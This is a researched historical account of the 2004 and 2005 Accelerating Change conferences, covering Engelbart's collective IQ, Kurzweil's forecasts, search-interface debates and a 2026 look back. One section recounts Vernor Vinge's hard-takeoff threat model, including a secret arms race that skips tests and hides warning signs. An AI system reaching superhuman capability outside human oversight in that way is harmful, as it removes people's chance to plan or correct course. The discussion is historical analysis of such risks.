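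Gordon Bell's talk raised the same question about memory. Bell was the test subject of MyLifeBits, a Microsoft project to digitise everything he had read, written or recorded, including letters, home movies, CDs and voice recordings. One attendee wanted the software for captioning photographs but couldn't see why anybody would document a whole life. Storage was getting cheap enough to keep everything, but labelling it or looking at it again still took just as much time.

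### Engelbart on collective intelligence

Douglas Engelbart's talk was the series' main statement of intelligence amplification. The slides survive, as does an audio recording, *Facilitating the Evolution of our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 2004). His argument started from the worry that the complexity and urgency of humanity's problems were increasing much faster than its combined ability to understand and cope with them, as he wrote in *Augmenting Society's Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 2004), an abstract for another conference that year. Engelbart saw acceleration as a large part of the problem, whereas Kurzweil saw it mainly as a promise.

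Engelbart defined a community's "Collective IQ" as its capability for dealing with complex, urgent problems. The community has to understand a problem adequately, find the best candidate solutions and work out what resources it has. Clever members are not enough, because they may not know what the others have learned. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *On Collective Intelligence* (2004) credited him with the view that groups increasingly have a collective IQ greater than the sum of their members' IQs. A well-connected group can clearly solve problems that its members couldn't solve separately, although the comparison makes no sense if taken literally, since IQ scores don't add up.

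Engelbart's remedy was to invest in the ability to improve, a strategy he had long called "bootstrapping". A group builds tools for working together, uses them to build better ones, and so gets faster at improving. This resembles the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops, in which each generation of technology helps to make the next. But Engelbart didn't expect this to happen by itself. He thought people who funded innovation were short-sighted and spent money on the wrong things, so somebody had to choose to pay for better collaboration.

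Engelbart's argument is weak on measurement, because he offered no scale for Collective IQ or for the difficulty of the world's problems, so nobody can check which is growing faster. Networks also don't always make groups wiser. Lada Adamic of HP Labs, another speaker, had studied how ideas spread between blogs like infections, and her team found that popular bloggers regularly took topics from obscure ones without saying so. This partly supports Engelbart's case, because ideas from little-known people do reach a wider audience, but readers find it harder to check an idea when they can't see where it came from. Still, his proposal takes less faith to accept than most of what the series offered, since better collaboration would be useful whether or not a singularity ever comes.

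### Promotion, blogs and the press

Much of the online publicity came from people with a stake in the event. Co-producer Mark Finnern (2004) posted *Shai Agassi Keynote*, which he called a "shameless promotion", on SAP's website. He recalled hearing Agassi in Munich with 5,000 others, which had felt like a Rolling Stones stadium concert, and promised readers a much closer view at Stanford and $50 off. On Slashdot, Jerry23 (2004) announced the closing debate in the programme's words in *Will Wright Vs. Jaron Lanier on Our Human Future*. Jerry23 was probably Jerry Paffendorf, the conference director.

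Reports of the conference were favorable. More than a month later, an attendee commented on Peter McCluskey's blog, agreeing with him that the focus on current developments was unexpected but mostly well done, and recalling a lot of excitement about Second Life. Another attendee, replying to Ondrejka's post, had never paid much attention to virtual worlds before. He joined Second Life on the Saturday and talked his girlfriend into joining on the Sunday, since they would be living on separate continents the next year.

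Newspaper coverage is hard to find. The Acceleration Studies Foundation wrote that several of its 35 press representatives came from "major media", but its *Press* (2004) page lists only a brochure, a flyer and four of the foundation's own press releases. The story that spread most widely online may have been a collision between a Segway and a Roomba in the demonstration area, which Slashdot picked up from Ondrejka's blog. Ondrejka wrote that the Segway went up and over the Roomba and that both kept running undamaged. Another witness said that the Segway backed off.

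Engelbart's talk reached people through the podcasts. The technology writer Jon Udell heard the recording, was "deeply inspired" by it, and met Engelbart at the next year's conference. Udell had known about the mouse but had not fully appreciated the purpose behind it, networked collaboration, which he described as "our first, last, and perhaps only line of defense" against the dangers to human survival.

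## The 2005 conference on artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification

The third conference returned to the singularity, which had almost disappeared from the programme the year before. Saturday was mostly about artificial intelligence and Sunday mostly about intelligence amplification. The two best-known speakers, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, gave their keynotes on Saturday. Vinge worried about how suddenly superhuman intelligence might arrive, and Kurzweil predicted dates for the steps towards it. Several of the engineers and scientists who spoke after them doubted that anyone knew how to build it.

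### Vinge on soft and hard takeoff

Vinge called his talk "Can We Avoid a Hard Takeoff?" A recording that Monsen mentions in *vernor vinge on accelerating change* runs about 40 minutes, and the slides survive as *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). Vinge thought the closest precedent for the singularity was the rise of humans among the animals. According to a blog post by Jon Udell, who also spoke at the conference, Vinge explained that you could bring Mark Twain to the present and explain the modern world to him in an afternoon, but you could never explain any of it to a goldfish.

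In a soft takeoff, the passage through the singularity takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Five months earlier, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge had said a hard takeoff would take a few days or even a few hours.

Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, because nobody would have time to plan. He compared any warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He listed three ways a hard takeoff could start: an innocent experiment with an unexpected side effect, a marketing coup, and the "chaotic climax of a military arms race". He didn't explain the last of these, but a country that fears its rival is ahead has a motive to work in secret, skip tests and switch on a system it doesn't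 yet understand. The secrecy would also hide the warning signs from everyone else.

He saw little point in banning the research. In his 1993 essay he had argued that the military and economic advantages of automation are so large that a country that forbids it only ensures someone else gets it first. He looked to intelligence amplification (IA) instead. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the singularity. Amplified researchers might keep up as events approached the runaway, and the internet could let many thoughtful people follow events and give advice.

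Vinge admitted that intelligence amplification (IA) might not slow the transition. It might even speed it up, since better tools for researchers also help those building AI. IA makes a takeoff safer only if it improves people's understanding faster than it improves the machines, and Vinge gave no reason to expect that.

Vinge's slides included another objection to intelligence amplification (IA), from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", whereas machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. He added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection except for that last point. He thought secret military work on IA would continue regardless, so he wanted to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it. Humanity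 as a whole, he wrote, is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

This is a better answer to the fear of a single amplified tyrant than to the fear of human aggression. People who share power can check one another, but they all have evolved brains, and many wars have been popular. Vinge discussed a related danger in a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He found it very unsettling that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest. But he didn't think this would necessarily be a disaster, because people who were getting smarter along with their machines would probably be more benign than most elites of the past. Gannis's alternative also has a problem, because today's AI systems are not designed from scratch in his sense. Language models learn from human writing and can pick up some of the baggage.

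Someone in the audience asked how to make money from a hard takeoff. Vinge offered to sell him insurance against one.

### "Murphy's law" and the limits of software

Vinge considered the singularity the most likely future, barring a catastrophe, but not certain. His main alternative was that "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law", meaning that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the hardware's power.

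Suppose effectiveness equals the base-10 logarithm of hardware power, and hardware power doubles every two years, so it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years.

| Year | Hardware power | Software effectiveness | Gain over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 thousand | 3 | – |
| 20 | 1 million | 6 | 100% |
| 40 | 1 billion | 9 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 trillion | 12 | 33% |

Each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same three points, so the exponential growth that Kurzweil charted would give software users only linear gains. Engineers would have to square the machine's power to double a program's effectiveness.

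Some software does behave like this. A chess program that examines every possible sequence of moves has to do roughly 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead, so its depth grows with the logarithm of its speed. Yet chess programs overtook the best human players. Logarithmic growth is slow, but it eventually passes any fixed level, including human intelligence if people don't amplify it.

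The law therefore prevents a singularity only if hardware also stops improving. In the USENIX talk, Vinge suggested that poor software would hold back research in physics and materials science, and hardware growth would then level off. This is the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops running in reverse. The signs would be failures of enormous software projects, programs that became more bloated but less useful, and demand for hardware that fell behind Moore's law. Vinge gave a whole talk on the subject in 2007, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*.

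### Kurzweil's keynote and *The Singularity Is Near*

The conference also served as a launch for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, due out four days later. The Acceleration Studies Foundation promised free signed copies to the first 200 people to register, though KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) gave the number as 250. The foundation said the book predicted a global "phase transition" around 2040, when computers may exceed many forms of higher human thinking.

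The fullest notes on the talk are in Tablet PC Thoughts' *Ray Kurzweil @ AC2005* (2005), a blog post from the same day. Kurzweil began with the dangers and said that people would need new technologies to protect them from the current ones. He then said that researchers were learning to switch off single genes by interfering with RNA, and he expected this to lead to drugs that stop cells from storing extra calories. He also described respirocytes, nanomachines that existed only as simulations and were meant to replace red blood cells. Another attendee noted his claim that someone who replaced 10% of their red blood cells with respirocytes could sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for hours.

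His closing slides gave forecasts for 2010 and 2029. By 2010, computers would "disappear" into clothing, glasses and the surroundings. People would always have a fast internet connection, see images written directly onto their retinas, enter full-immersion virtual reality and deal with computers mainly through virtual personalities. By 2029, $1,000 would buy a thousand times the computing power of a human brain, scientists would have finished reverse-engineering the brain, and computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. In an earlier book, he had predicted that computers would outpace the brain in computing power by 2020, according to Metroactive's *Gnarly Computations For the Future* (2005).

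*Podcasts* (2005), a note on the recordings, explains that Kurzweil defended such precise dates with an analogy from physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the behaviour of a whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of inventors and technology. The analogy is weak because physicists can average over an enormous number of molecules, none of which matters much on its own, whereas technology depends on a much smaller number of large projects that copy one another and compete for the same money.

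According to one attendee, the technology writer George Gilder said on the closing panel that Kurzweil's charts were all learning curves, or more exactly experience curves. On an experience curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that total doubles every year, cost falls exponentially over time, as Kurzweil's charts showed. But if yearly sales level off, each doubling takes longer than the last and cost falls more slowly. Gilder's remark gives a mechanism for Ilkka Tuomi's argument in 2003 that the growth of computing depended on demand.

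Udell wrote that the conference had "tons of slides" with exponential curves, most of them Kurzweil's, and that people were soon joking about the exponential growth of exponential-growth slides.

### Norvig, Rafer and Olshausen

Peter Norvig, Google's director of search quality, joked that the trouble with machine learning was that nobody knew how to do it. He described Google's approach as "AI in the middle", in which intelligent authors write trillions of words, the computer finds certain patterns in them, and intelligent readers make sense of the results. The abstract for a lecture he gave in Toronto two months later, included in *Peter Norvig talk from Google today* (2005), gives the reason for this approach. Written language is so imprecise and ambiguous that the best method at the time was to leave the understanding to the writers and readers.

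Yet Norvig also had strong evidence that machines might one day do more. *Accelerating Change, AI, and Peter Norvig* (2005) quotes an attendee's notes on his example of Arabic translation, which became more accurate as Google's system learned from more translated text. Norvig presented this as apparent intelligence emerging from more data. The developers of today's language models relied on the same effect at a far larger scale.

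Scott Rafer, an internet entrepreneur, went further than Norvig in "Smart Agents are People, not Software". According to Udell, Rafer said that strong AI, meaning true machine intelligence, did not exist and might not arrive in our lifetimes, but that people would get many of its benefits anyway from collaborative tagging and filtering. If thousands of readers label web pages, or a shop records which customers buy the same things, a simple program can make recommendations that look intelligent. Rafer was right that such systems would be useful and spread widely, but their success was not evidence about whether strong AI was possible.

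Thomas Malone of MIT made a similar case for people on the Sunday. He argued that cheaper communication had first allowed companies to become large and centralised, and was now allowing them to decentralise. He pointed out that if everyone who made a living on eBay worked for the company, it would be the second-largest employer in the United States. Other talks, including one on meditation and one on diet, were less closely related to IA.

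The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen raised the most serious difficulty for Kurzweil's timetable. In Udell's account, he described a piece of cortex that handles a patch of the retina only 14 by 14 pixels. It has about 100,000 neurons, but nobody knew how much computing they did. Each neuron might be a moderately complex adding machine or more powerful than a Pentium processor. Olshausen also said that this piece of cortex receives far more data as feedback from higher levels of the brain than from the eye.

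Suppose Kurzweil assumed that a neuron performs 1,000 simple operations a second, and it really performs 100 million, about as many as an early Pentium. Matching the brain would then take 100,000 times as much computing power as he estimated. At his rate of one doubling a year, this would delay the date by about 17 years. Even an error this large would therefore postpone his forecast rather than refute it, provided that the doublings continued.

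The error would do more damage to Kurzweil's plan for copying the brain. By Udell's summary, Kurzweil thought engineers could scan the brain in enough detail to transfer it to a computer by brute force, without understanding its algorithms. But someone who doesn't know what a neuron computes can't be sure which details the scan has to capture.

Dileep George of Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins had co-founded to build software modelled on the cortex, was more confident. He described the cortex as a hierarchy of memories in which each level recognises a sequence, passes its name upwards and sends a prediction of the next item back down. He demonstrated a program that recognised crude drawings despite visual noise. Tablet PC Thoughts' *Dileep George @ AC2005* (2005) called the demonstration "crude ... but very impressive". George expected commercial products in three to four years.

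### A conversational interface by 2015

The organisers hoped for a "lively, mud-slinging matchup" about when people would be able to talk to their computers. John Smart had long considered this conversational user interface one of the most important coming advances, and the Acceleration Studies Foundation proposed predicting its arrival from the length of search queries. The average query had grown from 1.3 words on AltaVista in 1998 to 2.7 on Google in 2005, roughly doubling in seven years. At that rate it would reach 5.4 words in 2012, about 7.3 in 2015 and 10.8 in 2019. The 2015 figure is half the length of an average spoken sentence, according to the foundation's figures.

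Two data points cannot show that growth is exponential. A straight line through the same points gives only 4.7 words in 2015, and the points came from different search engines. Query length also depends on what users have learned to expect. Ron Kaplan, who directed natural language research at the Palo Alto Research Center, pointed out in the debate that adding words to a search usually produced no results, which gave people a good reason to keep their queries short.

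Rodriguez (2005) took detailed notes on the debate in *Progress in Search*. Kaplan compared using a search engine to talking to a one-year-old. He wanted something like an intelligent research assistant. If you asked what had prevented the strike at Northwest Airlines, it would ask whether you meant the mechanics or the flight attendants. This is hard because speakers leave so much unsaid. In "The fish seemed ready to eat", only the context shows whether the fish is hungry or cooked. Kaplan thought the solution would need accurate speech recognition, grammatical analysis, formal knowledge about the world, and models of the user and the dialogue. He predicted that search engines would reach the level of an eight-year-old by 2010, after two more cycles of Moore's law.

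Two cycles would make computers only four times as powerful. Under Vinge's "Murphy's law", that would add just two small steps, so Kaplan was counting on big improvements in software.

Marti Hearst of Berkeley, who advised Yahoo on search, thought good interface design could make up for much of what computers failed to understand, by limiting the user's choices or suggesting the next question. She also showed how a search engine can learn spelling from its users. It links a bad misspelling to a slightly better and more common one, and continues until it reaches the correct word. The method works only because there are so many queries to compare. Hearst expected online travel agencies to become more like human travel agents in about four years, and she expected a pretty good desktop assistant in five. In her answer to Edge's question that year, *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You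 Cannot Prove It?* (Hearst, 2005), she had called the search problem solvable, at least for answers that somebody had written down and made public.

The mud-slinging didn't happen. Kaplan and Hearst differed about methods, but both expected major progress by about 2010, well before the organisers' date.

### The forecasts in 2026

They were all too early. By 2015 Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa could answer short requests like those the organisers had imagined, such as a cook asking an oven how to bake a pie, but they were poor at longer conversations. Something like Kaplan's research assistant arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. Its developers trained one large network on huge amounts of text instead of assembling most of Kaplan's components.

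Kurzweil's predictions for 2010 were mostly premature, apart from fast mobile internet. He did better on the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges in five-minute typed conversations mistook the language model GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human 73% of the time. His hardware forecasts have been less accurate. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, but a $1,999 graphics card released in 2025 performs only about 10^14 at standard precision. Neuroscientists are also far from reverse-engineering the human brain. Computers learned to converse without the brain scans he had expected them to need, using methods closer to Norvig's translation example.

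Norvig now thinks artificial general intelligence is already here, in the sense of general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. In the interview *AGI Is Here* (Digital Disruption, 2025), he said it arrived too gradually for anyone to notice a singularity moment. This fits a soft takeoff so far, but it doesn't settle Vinge's question, which was about intelligence beyond the human level. A hard takeoff would by definition come without obvious warning, so years of gradual progress can't rule one out. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in notes for a later talk (Vinge, 2010).

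### Reception

Metro Silicon Valley, a free weekly, previewed the conference in a friendly column and promised a "multidisciplinary jumble of intellectual revolutionaries". The columnist took the definitions of AI and IA almost word for word from the organisers and devoted much of the column to the science fiction writer Rudy Rucker, a speaker who was also the columnist's friend and former professor.

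Udell wrote that a few vocal attendees were unhappy with Norvig and Rafer because they had come to hear about true machine intelligence, not networks that help people think. Udell sided with the speakers. He allowed that Kurzweil might be right, but preferred to work with "ordinary human intelligence, social systems, and networks" in the meantime. His own talk was about people adding notes to shared online maps. He had worried that it would make him look like a goldfish in a room of post-humans, but it was fairly well received.

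Returning attendees were less impressed. One who had been to all three conferences thought this one slightly worse than the others but still worth the trip. Another was somewhat disappointed and thought it might have been great for newcomers but offered too little new to anyone who had attended the first. Kurzweil and several other speakers had appeared before, and his main argument had changed little since 2001.

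The book attracted more press attention than the conference. In *2045*, published in the San Jose *Mercury News*, Langberg (2005) wrote that Kurzweil made a compelling case for ideas that "may sound crazy". Any newspaper reports of the conference itself are hard to trace.
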